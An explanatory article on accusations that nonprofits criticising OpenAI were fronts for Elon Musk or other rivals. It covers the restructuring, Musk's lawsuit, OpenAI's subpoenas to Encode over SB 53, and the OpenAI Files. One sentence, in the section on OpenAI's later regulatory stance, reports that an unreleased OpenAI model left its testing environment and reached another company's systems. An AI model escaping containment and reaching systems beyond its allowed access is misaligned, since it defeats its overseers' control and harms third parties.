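# Claims that AI safety critics act as fronts for rival developers

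## OpenAI's restructuring, Musk's lawsuit and the charge against critics

A front group presents itself as independent while a hidden backer funds or directs it. Since 2025, AI companies and their allies have made this charge, or hinted at it, against nonprofits that criticise them. In the best-known case, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, served legal demands in 2025 on at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its plan to change its corporate form, and suggested that Elon Musk or other competitors might be funding or directing them. Similar claims followed about Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and the groups that campaign for AI regulation.

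OpenAI had some reason to suspect that Musk was involved. He helped found the company, gave it about $38 million, left, started a competing developer called xAI, and then sued to stop the restructuring that the nonprofits opposed. But the nonprofits also had objections that arose from OpenAI's unusual structure and did not depend on him.

### The nonprofit and the restructuring

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its founders, including Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wanted to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. According to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, Musk and other backers pledged $1 billion, and the lab committed to developing AGI safely, openly and for everyone's benefit.

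As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shares to sell, and by 2017 its founders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed. They agreed to add a for-profit arm but disagreed about who would run it. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to be chief executive, with most of the equity and a majority of the board. The other founders refused, and they also rejected his proposal to merge OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. Musk left the board in February 2018.

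In 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" arm controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed limit, and any profit beyond that went to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and much more later.

In autumn 2024, it became public that OpenAI was considering replacing this arrangement. In May 2025 the company abandoned a plan that would have loosened the nonprofit's control much more than the final version did. The restructuring it completed that October turned the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit gave up its claim on profits above the caps and received a stake of about 26 percent, along with control rights. OpenAI gave financial reasons for the change. Its competitors could offer investors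 and staff ordinary shares, and investors in its latest funding rounds had insisted on terms that let them back out, or reclaim their money with interest, if OpenAI did not simplify its structure.

Charities and safety groups saw different problems in the restructuring. American law requires a charity's assets to stay with its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general enforce the rule. The California charities that took their concerns to the state's attorney general were worried largely about price. If OpenAI built AGI, the profits above the caps might be far larger than everything the investors were due, so trading the nonprofit's claim to those profits for a fixed percentage of shares could be a very bad deal for the public. It was also unclear who was negotiating on the public's behalf. According to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, the boards of the nonprofit and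 the company were identical except for one person by the time Musk's case came to trial.

Safety groups cared more about control. A board that owes nothing to investors can, at least in principle, delay a profitable product because it is dangerous, and the groups doubted that the new company's directors would do so. Twelve former OpenAI employees agreed. In April 2025 they filed an amicus brief (a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case) in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots.

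### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk first sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court in February 2024. He withdrew that case in June, the day before a hearing, and filed a larger one in federal court in August. His central claim was that he had donated to a charity, which Altman and Brockman then turned into a business to enrich themselves. In November 2024 xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI, joined the suit as a plaintiff, and the complaint grew to 26 claims, some of them about competition.

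That same month Musk asked for an order blocking the change while the case continued. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), but she offered a fast trial of the core claims and proposed to put the rest on hold. Because of this split, parts of the dispute continued after the trial.

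While the judge was still considering the request, Musk tried to buy the nonprofit's assets. On 10 February 2025 his lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer of $97.375 billion on behalf of xAI and a group of investors. The board unanimously rejected it four days later.

In counterclaims filed on 9 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the offer as a "sham bid" and the latest step in a long campaign of harassment. By OpenAI's account, the campaign began in March 2023, when Musk quietly incorporated xAI and, days later, backed a public call for a six-month pause on AI more advanced than OpenAI's newest model. A few weeks after that, his lawyer demanded confidential OpenAI documents on the ground that Musk was a worried former donor, without mentioning that he was building a competitor. Public insults and the lawsuits followed, along with letters urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware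 to make the nonprofit auction its assets.

OpenAI's most detailed allegations concern the bid. It alleged that the offer came with no proof of financing and that none of the investors had examined the business. One of them, Ron Baron, said on television that he had committed $5 million, and suggested that the aim was to get "discovery" and see "behind the wall" at OpenAI. OpenAI also alleged that the price was a joking reference to a character in a science fiction novel. It said that the bid had taken up money and staff time and had complicated its fundraising and the restructuring. It sought damages and a court order against further interference, under California's unfair competition law and the rule against wrongfully disrupting another party's expected business.

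Much of this is documented, including when xAI was founded and what the letter offered. The motive is OpenAI's inference, and Musk's conduct fits more than one. He could sincerely believe that his former partners betrayed a charity and also hope to profit from their trouble. More relevant to the charge against critics, the counterclaims name only Musk and xAI as opponents and don't accuse any nonprofit of wrongdoing.

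On 12 August 2025 Gonzalez Rogers declined to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims. The Hill's *Judge rejects Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI harassment claims* reported that she found them "sufficient" to go forward. At that stage, this meant that the alleged facts, if true, could support a legal claim; she had not yet heard evidence on whether they were true. The Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reported that her order also dismissed three of Musk's claims, two of them for racketeering.

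Discovery, which Baron mentioned, is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side obtains evidence from the other and from third parties. The main tool for getting evidence from third parties is the subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. The dispute between Musk and OpenAI reached the nonprofits through subpoenas.

Musk had dropped his fraud claims by the time the trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). The remaining claims were breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. After the judge expressed concern that Musk might use the trial to enrich himself, he promised to seek no award for himself, xAI or any fund he controlled (MLex, 2026, *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case*). He wanted the money to go to OpenAI's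 nonprofit, and he still wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit company dismantled.

On 18 May 2026, after eleven days of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, because he had known of the conduct he complained of for longer than the three-year limit. The jury was only advisory, but the judge immediately adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

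OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the finding confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor" (NPR report, Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, 2026). The finding did not confirm this, because the jury answered a question about dates and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust or why Musk had sued.

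Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk loses his $134 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date by which Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI's counterclaims had been set aside for later and were still pending on the day of the verdict, and Musk's lawyer wanted permission to appeal without waiting for them. As of early December 2026, the press seems to have reported neither a filed appeal nor a ruling on the counterclaims, so no court is known to have decided whether Musk's bid for OpenAI was a sham.

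Musk's companies have also fought OpenAI in other lawsuits. In June 2026 a San Francisco judge dismissed a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of inducing an engineer to steal its trade secrets, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). An antitrust suit over the chatbot market goes before a Texas jury in March 2027, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), citing Reuters.

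### Four claims in one word

Nobody disputes that OpenAI had a rich and persistent opponent in Elon Musk, who had a competing business. What that implies about OpenAI's other critics depends on what "front" means. People use the word for at least four claims: that a rival created the group, that a rival funds it, that a rival coordinates with it, or merely that the two want the same outcome. Proving one of these claims doesn't necessarily prove another, since a group can take a rival's money without ever discussing strategy with it, or plan every move with a rival that gives it no money.

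The claim that a rival created a nonprofit could be supported by records showing who registered it, chose its first directors and paid its first bills, by evidence of earlier discussions, or by testimony from the people involved. OpenAI's counterclaims include an example of a documented registration from 2017, when Musk had his wealth manager register a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., as shown by a dated certificate. Dates can also refute the claim, since a group that was already campaigning before the dispute began cannot have been created because of it.

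For funding, the evidence is payments: bank records, grant agreements, the accounts of any foundation or company that passed the money along. A charity's public tax return usually leaves out its donors' names, so a clean return proves little. And a payment, once found, still needs a size and a date. A gift that made up two percent of a budget five years before the dispute is weak evidence of anything. (This kind of help, whether it comes as money, direction or something else, is what "rival backing" means here: support for a critic of one AI developer from a competing developer or its owner. Backing that a group openly declares does not make it a front, because nothing is hidden.)

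Funding also does not amount to control, as OpenAI's own case illustrates. One of its lawyers, Sarah Eddy, argued at the trial that Musk's $38 million had come with no strings attached. If she was right, OpenAI took Musk's money and then did what he least wanted, and a critic who once took his money could also argue that it came without conditions.

Coordination is harder to prove, because it consists of communication. The evidence would be messages, shared drafts, an agreed division of work, or instructions that the group then followed. A close relationship is not enough. Gonzalez Rogers considered a similar question in her March 2025 order, after xAI claimed that OpenAI and Microsoft had conspired to keep investors away from competitors. xAI relied mainly on three newspaper articles. The judge gave them little weight, and held that Microsoft's large investment in OpenAI did not by itself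 show an agreement between the two. Antitrust law has its own tests, and a journalist or a voter may reasonably settle for less proof than a court, but anyone who accuses a nonprofit of coordinating with Musk still has to show an agreement, beyond any ties between them.

Public statements are enough to show that a critic agrees with Musk about the restructuring. That agreement is almost no evidence of hidden backing, because an independent critic would oppose the restructuring just as a front would. For example, OpenAI complained that Musk's bid put an artificially high floor under the value of the nonprofit's assets. A charity that wanted the nonprofit to get full value might have welcomed that effect without ever having spoken to Musk.

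A group's conduct is more informative when its stated principles conflict with the rival's interests. Musk's offer would have moved the nonprofit's assets to private investors, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to keep them under charitable control, so one test is whether a group that opposed the restructuring also opposed the bid. Another is how the group treats xAI. Safety researchers have generally been critical of xAI, and OpenAI itself, in its counterclaims, quotes a study that scored xAI's risk management at zero out of five. The fact that the score was useful to OpenAI is not evidence that OpenAI paid for it.

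## Encode and the subpoenas served during the SB 53 debate

The best-known of OpenAI's subpoenas went to Encode, an advocacy group with three full-time employees. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, and it first campaigned against harms from algorithms in areas such as criminal justice. She has since grown more worried about catastrophic risks from much more capable AI. Goldman reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) that she was still in college and not yet working for Encode full-time when the dispute became public.

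OpenAI had reason to take an interest in Encode because the group had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case and was co-sponsoring SB 53, a California bill to regulate the largest AI developers, including OpenAI. The brief gave OpenAI a plausible reason to ask about Musk. OpenAI also asked for Encode's communications about SB 53, though the bill gave it no such reason.

### The brief and the bill

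Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (27 December 2024) supported only the part of Musk's request for an injunction that would have stopped the restructuring. It took no position on the rest, including xAI's complaint about access to investors.

A court deciding on an injunction has to consider the public interest when the effects reach beyond the parties. Encode argued that the public had a strong interest in the safety of advanced AI and that the restructuring would harm it. Under Delaware law, a charity's directors have a duty to its charitable purpose, while a public benefit corporation's directors have to weigh the public benefit but owe no duty to the public itself.

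Encode also pointed to OpenAI's promise in its charter to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and to start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. Encode doubted that a company with investors to repay could legally do this. It also quoted a 2022 message in which Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety", a power the board would lose in the restructuring.

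The brief's last argument is the most relevant to the charge that Encode was working for Musk. Encode wrote that control over AGI was itself a charitable asset, and that the nonprofit should not give it up at any price to a for-profit company with no enforceable commitment to safety. By that reasoning, the nonprofit also had to refuse the bid Musk made six weeks later. Musk would have had little reason to fund such an argument, although he may not have been planning a bid in December.

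As is usual in such briefs, Encode stated that no lawyer for any party had written any of it and that only Encode and its lawyers had paid for it. In a press release, Encode (2024) quoted supportive statements from two AI researchers, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

Encode's work on SB 53 began before the lawsuit, with an earlier, stricter bill called SB 1047. Encode co-sponsored both bills, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. In California, outside groups that co-sponsor a bill can help negotiate its text. Revanur told the podcast 80,000 Hours that Encode had fought to keep the bill applicable to models that companies use internally but don't release. The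 supporters had to give up a requirement for independent audits. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

### The nine requests

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still under negotiation, OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). A sheriff's deputy served Calvin at home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

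The most repeated detail of the story, that a deputy came to Calvin's door, may mean little. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the company's outside law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. The decision to serve Calvin personally is harder to explain, since such papers usually go only to an organisation's corporate address, according to Revanur.

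Press coverage in September described the subpoenas as a search for links to Musk and to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. On 10 October, after Newsom had signed SB 53, Calvin revealed on X that OpenAI had also demanded his private communications about the bill. Kwon responded by publishing the full list of nine requests, which thezvi transcribed in *OpenAI #15*, a commentary very hostile to the company. The requests refer to "You or ENCODE", so the list seems to come from the subpoena to Calvin himself.

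Six of the nine were mainly about Musk and his possible allies. OpenAI asked for documents on:

- any part that Musk or his associates had played in forming Encode
- any gifts, grants, loans or investments from Musk, made directly or indirectly
- any involvement of Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, in Encode's advocacy about OpenAI
- Encode's communications with any of them about OpenAI or the lawsuit
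- any involvement of Musk in an open letter that called on OpenAI to be more transparent about the restructuring
- Musk's bid of February 2025, or any other bid for OpenAI or its assets

These requests covered Encode's creation, its funding and any coordination with Musk, so the answers could test the charge. The question about Encode's creation was easy to answer because Revanur founded the group three years before Musk incorporated xAI. The question about Musk's money was narrow, and even thezvi did not object to it. OpenAI could also have asked Musk for records of the same payments and messages, since he was a party to the lawsuit, though it may not have trusted him to hand everything over.

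Meta was on the list because Musk had reportedly tried to bring Zuckerberg into his bid. The Future of Life Institute was a more promising lead because it did fund Encode. Its page *Encode* (2025), published that February, records a $250,000 grant for general support. But the grant could connect Encode to Musk only if the institute was acting for him, and Encode's files were unlikely to show whether it was. OpenAI subpoenaed the institute and its president separately.

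In a seventh request, OpenAI asked for all of Encode's funding sources, including the name of every donor and the amount and date of every gift. If Musk had paid through an intermediary without Encode's knowledge, a full list of donors might have revealed the intermediary, which the narrower question about Musk's money could not have done. But OpenAI would also have learned the name of everyone else who had given money. Encode says that its donors include ordinary employees of all the leading AI companies. If any of OpenAI's employees had given by August 2025, the company was asking for the names of its own staff who had helped pay for a campaign to regulate it. OpenAI could have asked only about large gifts, or only about gifts made after Musk first sued.

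The remaining two requests had much less to do with Musk. One was for every document about OpenAI's governance or structure and any change to it. The group had spent months campaigning against the restructuring, so this covered most of its work on the subject, including private discussions with allies. The other requests would generally have already covered anything in those files that involved Musk.

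The other request was for all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". It mentioned Musk's involvement only as one example of what it covered. If Musk had secretly helped Encode with the bill, most of the messages proving it would already have fallen under the request about his involvement in Encode's lobbying and policy positions on OpenAI. The SB 53 request mainly added correspondence that did not involve him. Calvin said that this included texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Such messages could show how the bill's supporters planned to get it passed and who had been talking to them, but they could do very little to show that Musk was behind the bill.

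### Kwon's defence

Kwon explained the subpoena in a statement on 10 October. He wrote that Musk wanted to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit and that the company was defending itself. He said Encode was one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. In his view, a safety organisation siding with Musk raised "legitimate questions about what is going on", and OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest.

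Kwon described subpoenas as a routine way to gather facts. He said that any outsider who gets involved in a lawsuit should expect them, that they were not an accusation of wrongdoing, and that Encode could say so if it had no relevant documents. He also denied that the subpoenas were aimed at regulation. OpenAI "did not oppose SB53", he wrote, and had only commented on how to harmonise the bill with other standards. He added that OpenAI had been one of the first companies to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI, that it let American and British government institutes test its models, and that its employees had been free to support SB 1047 publicly.

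Calvin had already answered the main charge in his thread, saying that Musk did not fund Encode, had never spoken to its staff and was not behind SB 53. He conceded that a request limited to Encode's funders and its contacts with Musk might have been made in good faith. But he thought the demand for his private messages about the bill showed bad faith, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

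Kwon's first point, that a safety group had sided with Musk, was weak evidence of anything hidden. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, replied that most people in AI safety were sceptical of the restructuring, so a safety group did not need a secret reason to oppose it. Encode also had an obvious reason to file quickly, since the judge had scheduled a hearing on the injunction for 14 January 2025 and a brief filed much later would have been useless.

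Kwon was right that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Encode lists seven foundations and charities on its *Donate* page, including the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, but gives no amounts and does not name individual donors. It also says there that it refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at leading AI companies. That policy would exclude Musk, who runs xAI, although outsiders cannot verify that Encode follows it.

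In September, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, had raised a broader question than whether Musk was paying the critics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, she wanted to know whether their backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors". A list of foundations does not settle that, because a foundation's donors may own shares in an AI company. Apart from Musk's companies, Meta was the only competitor that OpenAI named in its requests to Calvin.

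Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, disputed that the subpoena was routine. He said that nonprofits file amicus briefs all the time and that it is highly unusual to subpoena them for it. He noted that Delaware's attorney general had filed a brief in the same case, and added that OpenAI could find out who had paid for Encode's brief by reading the statement in it. Page had an interest in the dispute, since he had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups on a letter against the restructuring. His last point also answers only part of Kwon's question, because a group can pay for a brief out of its ordinary budget, and a rival can supply much of that budget.

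In a second statement, Kwon said that critics were making too much of the word "all" in the SB 53 request. He said lawyers typically begin with broad language and then negotiate over what the recipient will produce. This is a reasonable description of how document requests often work, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI included SB 53 when it could have asked only about Musk's part in the bill.

Timothy Lee, a journalist, said he had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving like this. He suggested that OpenAI may have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, without planning to intimidate anyone. That would explain why the requests were so broad, but Kwon defended the lawyers' work when he could have blamed them.

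### OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom

Kwon's claim that OpenAI did not oppose SB 53 can be checked against a letter the company sent to Newsom on 11 August 2025, the same month it served the subpoenas. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, did not mention SB 53 by name. He asked California to treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it had signed a parallel framework such as the European code or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant US federal agency.

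OpenAI would have qualified almost immediately. Lehane wrote in the same letter that the company had announced plans to sign the European code and had committed to working with a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on testing its models.

The argument for a rule of this kind is respectable. Lehane wrote that the European code already contained requirements similar to those California was considering, and a company may reasonably not want to prove the same thing twice. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a "patchwork" of state rules could slow innovation without making AI safer. But under Lehane's proposal, the federal agreement would have been enough by itself. A company can let a federal agency test its models for national security risks without agreeing to publish a safety framework or protect whistleblowers. Calvin said that OpenAI wanted to waive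 all of the bill's requirements for any company that did evaluation work with the federal government, which is close to what Lehane asked for.

Kwon's claim may still be true in a narrow sense. OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which opposed the earlier bill, has "OPPOSE" in its subject line, while the letter of August 2025 has no such label. Even the narrow claim is somewhat doubtful, because an editorial correction in the published transcript of Revanur's interview has her saying that OpenAI "had ceased to be" formally opposed to SB 53 by that summer, which implies that it once was. She added that Encode knew from conversations in Sacramento that the company was still lobbying against the bill.

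Whatever its formal position, OpenAI was asking for a change that would have freed it from most or all of the bill's duties. Calling this "comments for harmonization" leaves out the most important part. The lobbying also makes the subpoena's request for Encode's messages about SB 53 look worse, because it gave OpenAI a use for them that had nothing to do with Musk. This suggests a motive but doesn't prove that OpenAI acted on it. The lawsuit's own timetable could explain why the subpoenas went out in August, and nobody seems to have published evidence that OpenAI's lobbyists helped write the requests.

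### Encode's answer and what followed

Encode replied formally that Musk did not fund it and that it would not hand over any documents. Its lawyers also sent an objection explaining why Calvin would not produce his private communications. "They have not said anything since," Calvin told Goldman in October 2025.

Kwon gave a slightly different account. He said that the two sides' lawyers had been in contact and had been civil, and that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the materials and refused to respond to other requests. He wrote that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, but "discovery is now closed, and that's that". Both accounts can be true if the lawyers spoke before Encode sent its objection. In both, OpenAI received no documents and let the matter drop.

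That outcome suggests that OpenAI put a fairly low value on what it might find, since a company that expected to find proof of Musk's money would have had good reason to ask the court to enforce the subpoena. It doesn't prove Encode's denial, however, because a court fight would have cost OpenAI money and it might have lost.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to Calvin's thread by writing that "this doesn't seem great", and acknowledged that he might be risking his career by posting it. He was speaking for himself and took no position on SB 53. He agreed with the company that Musk was "certainly out to get us" and had an extensive reach. But he thought that there was enough public material to fight Musk with, and that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

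Achiam compared the episode to an earlier crisis over agreements that had stopped former employees from criticising the company. OpenAI had admitted and corrected that mistake, and he thought the lesson was that it could lose the public's trust by even seeming to target "the little guy". His posts show that a senior employee could believe that Musk was waging a campaign against OpenAI and still object to treating Encode as part of it. They are not evidence about OpenAI's motive, because Achiam didn't claim to know how the lawyers had chosen their requests.

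Encode later softened its tone. In a public statement, it called OpenAI's concerns about collusion reasonable and said the company wanted to be a force for good, but maintained that the subpoenas fell well below the standard OpenAI should meet. Qureshi (2026) interviewed Revanur for 80,000 Hours in late May 2026 and suggested that the softer tone looked like appeasement by a group OpenAI had frightened. Revanur disagreed. She said that Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists over every future state bill, and that she had wanted to make the incident public without ruling out cooperation. She added that relations had improved "quite a bit" since then, and that OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill requiring independent audits, a measure SB 53's supporters had been forced to drop.

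No evidence of a link between Encode and Musk seems to have emerged since. On a 2026 web page about its dispute with Musk, OpenAI alleges that he ran a smear campaign through intermediaries and coordinated with Zuckerberg, but the page does not name Encode or any other nonprofit critic. Encode has also criticized xAI. After the verdict in May 2026, TIME's *Musk's Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI's Struggles* quoted Calvin as saying that xAI was renting out its computing resources because too few people wanted to use its models.

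OpenAI's position on the law has also changed. In August 2026 the company asked California for more regulation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It wanted the state to strengthen SB 53 by adding cybersecurity rules and monitoring models during training, according to Goryachev (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its unreleased models had left its testing environment and reached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

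## The OpenAI Files and the Midas Project

On 18 June 2025, two months before the subpoenas reached Encode, two watchdog groups published *The OpenAI Files* (2025), an online dossier on OpenAI. The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025) gives its length as more than 50 pages and 10,000 words. That August, OpenAI subpoenaed one of the groups, the Midas Project, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, looking for a link to Musk. Nothing on the public record connects either group to Musk, though both have taken money from funders that invested in Anthropic.

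Johnston came from the animal welfare movement, where campaigners put public pressure on a company until it changes a practice. He founded the Midas Project in early 2024 to do the same to AI developers. In its launch post, the group announced its first major campaign, against Cognition, a startup that makes coding agents and had said almost nothing publicly about how it would check them for danger. The Tech Oversight Project is a larger group in Washington that campaigns for laws on antitrust, privacy, online safety and AI. Its *About Us* page lists Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon as the companies the group wants to rein in, at least two of which compete with OpenAI.

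The Files cover four subjects: the restructuring, Sam Altman's integrity as chief executive, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. They argue that OpenAI was giving up a legal duty to the public so that investors could earn unlimited returns. They also accuse it of silencing employees, breaking safety commitments and letting directors with possible conflicts of interest decide on the restructuring. They call for the company to keep its profit caps, put its mission first and accept stronger oversight.

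Most of the material was already public. Johnston had been collecting it for about a year from sources including company disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and press reports, and he told The Verge that the project was "archival". *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) notes that news outlets had reported much of the content over the years. The press release *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (Tech Oversight Project, 2025) counts more than 200 sources, including "testimonies from dozens of ex-employees". The three former executives quoted on the site's front page had all spoken in published sources, although that phrase suggests a large body of private interviews. Johnston also spoke in confidence with former employees and other people close to the company, which became important when the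 subpoenas arrived.

The OpenAI Files are an argument by opponents of the restructuring, with the sources attached, although Johnston said that the groups were only presenting information and that readers could draw their own conclusions. The Files call the restructuring "the final unmasking of a company", and in the press release Sacha Haworth, who runs Tech Oversight, said that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members".

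### Tracing the accusations

The easiest accusation to check is that OpenAI planned to remove the caps on investors' profits, which had been at most 100 times their investment. The OpenAI Files sets two of the company's own posts side by side. In March 2019 OpenAI promised to put its mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". In December 2024 it announced a plan for a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, whose owners can earn any amount. The restructuring completed in October 2025 removed the caps, as The OpenAI Files had predicted.

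They added that OpenAI had admitted making the change "to appease investors". "Appease" is their word, but OpenAI's lawyers did write that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because of the company's unusual structure, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had put in $30 billion on terms that let it take back $10 billion if the restructuring fell through.

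The OpenAI Files also predicted that the nonprofit would keep control mainly in appearance. The evidence on this is mixed. The press release warned that the restructuring could hand managerial control to a corporation with duties to shareholders, but the final version left the nonprofit with more control rights than that implies. It is less clear whether the nonprofit uses them. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, found "early warning signs" that the nonprofit was overseeing the company less closely than the agreements with the state attorneys general intended, and might lack the staff and access to do better. The campaign is not neutral, and it acknowledged that much of the relevant information isn't public.

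The accusation that OpenAI silenced its former employees is very well supported, and readers can confirm it without trusting the Midas Project. The OpenAI Files took it from Vox, a news site whose reporter had seen the company's exit agreement in May 2024. The agreement barred departing employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke it, could lose shares they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars. Fortune (2024) quoted a former employee who had posted about signing such an agreement more than a year earlier, purely to avoid that loss. Achiam later recalled this crisis when he objected to the subpoenas.

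The doubts about Altman are harder to check. The Files quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, as saying that Altman was not "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said she did not feel comfortable about him leading the company to AGI. Both remarks come from an article by Karen Hao in The Atlantic and date from before the speakers left OpenAI. Readers can confirm that Hao reported the remarks, but they have to trust her that Sutskever and Murati made them.

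Later reporting makes Hao's account of Sutskever's views more credible. In 2026 The New Yorker described about 70 pages of memos on Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that Sutskever had compiled in the autumn of 2023. According to ForkLog, one memo opens by accusing Altman of a consistent tendency to lie. The memos are strong evidence that Sutskever believed this, but they don't prove on their own that he was right. Other parts of the magazine's investigation relied on anonymous sources, which Gizmodo emphasised in its headline, *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman's Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report*.

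Some of these witnesses now have a commercial interest in OpenAI's failure. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on controlling very advanced AI, wrote on X on 17 May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic less than two weeks later. Dario Amodei, who kept private notes critical of Altman while at OpenAI, is Anthropic's chief executive, and Sutskever and Murati have each founded an AI company. These interests are a reason for some caution, but the witnesses formed their opinions inside OpenAI, where they could see how Altman behaved, and readers know who they are and where they went.

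Claims about broken safety promises usually pair a public promise with private evidence that it was broken. OpenAI publicly promised Leike's team 20 percent of the computing power the company had at the time. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never received it and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

On conflicts of interest, The OpenAI Files acknowledged that it was offering a "best guess" at Altman's personal investments in companies that did business with OpenAI or might do so, such as Helion Energy, Reddit and Stripe. Helen Toner, a former director, had already said in a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund, according to Fortune (2024).

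In May 2026, Brockman testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The House Oversight Committee (2026) of the US Congress wrote to Altman that week about another disclosure, that Brockman also held stakes in two startups Altman had backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. Outsiders had not been able to see these financial ties between two of OpenAI's most powerful executives, which are the kind of problem the Files describe. The disclosures did not confirm the Files' list of Altman's own investments.

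Musk's lawyer also questioned Brockman about a 2017 journal entry in which he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" OpenAI objects to how Musk's side has used Brockman's notes. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* quotes longer passages from them and argues that Brockman and Sutskever were willing to keep OpenAI a nonprofit if it could raise enough money. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so it didn't have to choose between these readings.

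### The statement of independence

The OpenAI Files states at the foot of its site that it received "no funding, editorial direction, assistance, or support of any kind" from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI. The statement was evidently written in expectation of questions about the project's backers.

The statement is more useful than a general claim of independence because it names the most likely suspects and covers both money and direction, so one bank transfer or email could prove it false. The work of both groups depends on accusing companies of dishonesty, and they would lose most of their credibility if that happened. They also made the statement two months before OpenAI served the subpoenas, so it was not a response to them.

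But the statement comes from the people under suspicion, and outsiders cannot audit it. It also leaves a gap, because the authors could take money from an Anthropic shareholder and still truthfully say they have no support from the company. The Midas Project's donation policy has the same gap. On its fundraising page, the group promises to refuse direct contributions from the companies it monitors and from their leaders. It reserves the right to decline other gifts that might compromise its independence, but it does not rule out money from the companies' investors.

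### The subpoenas

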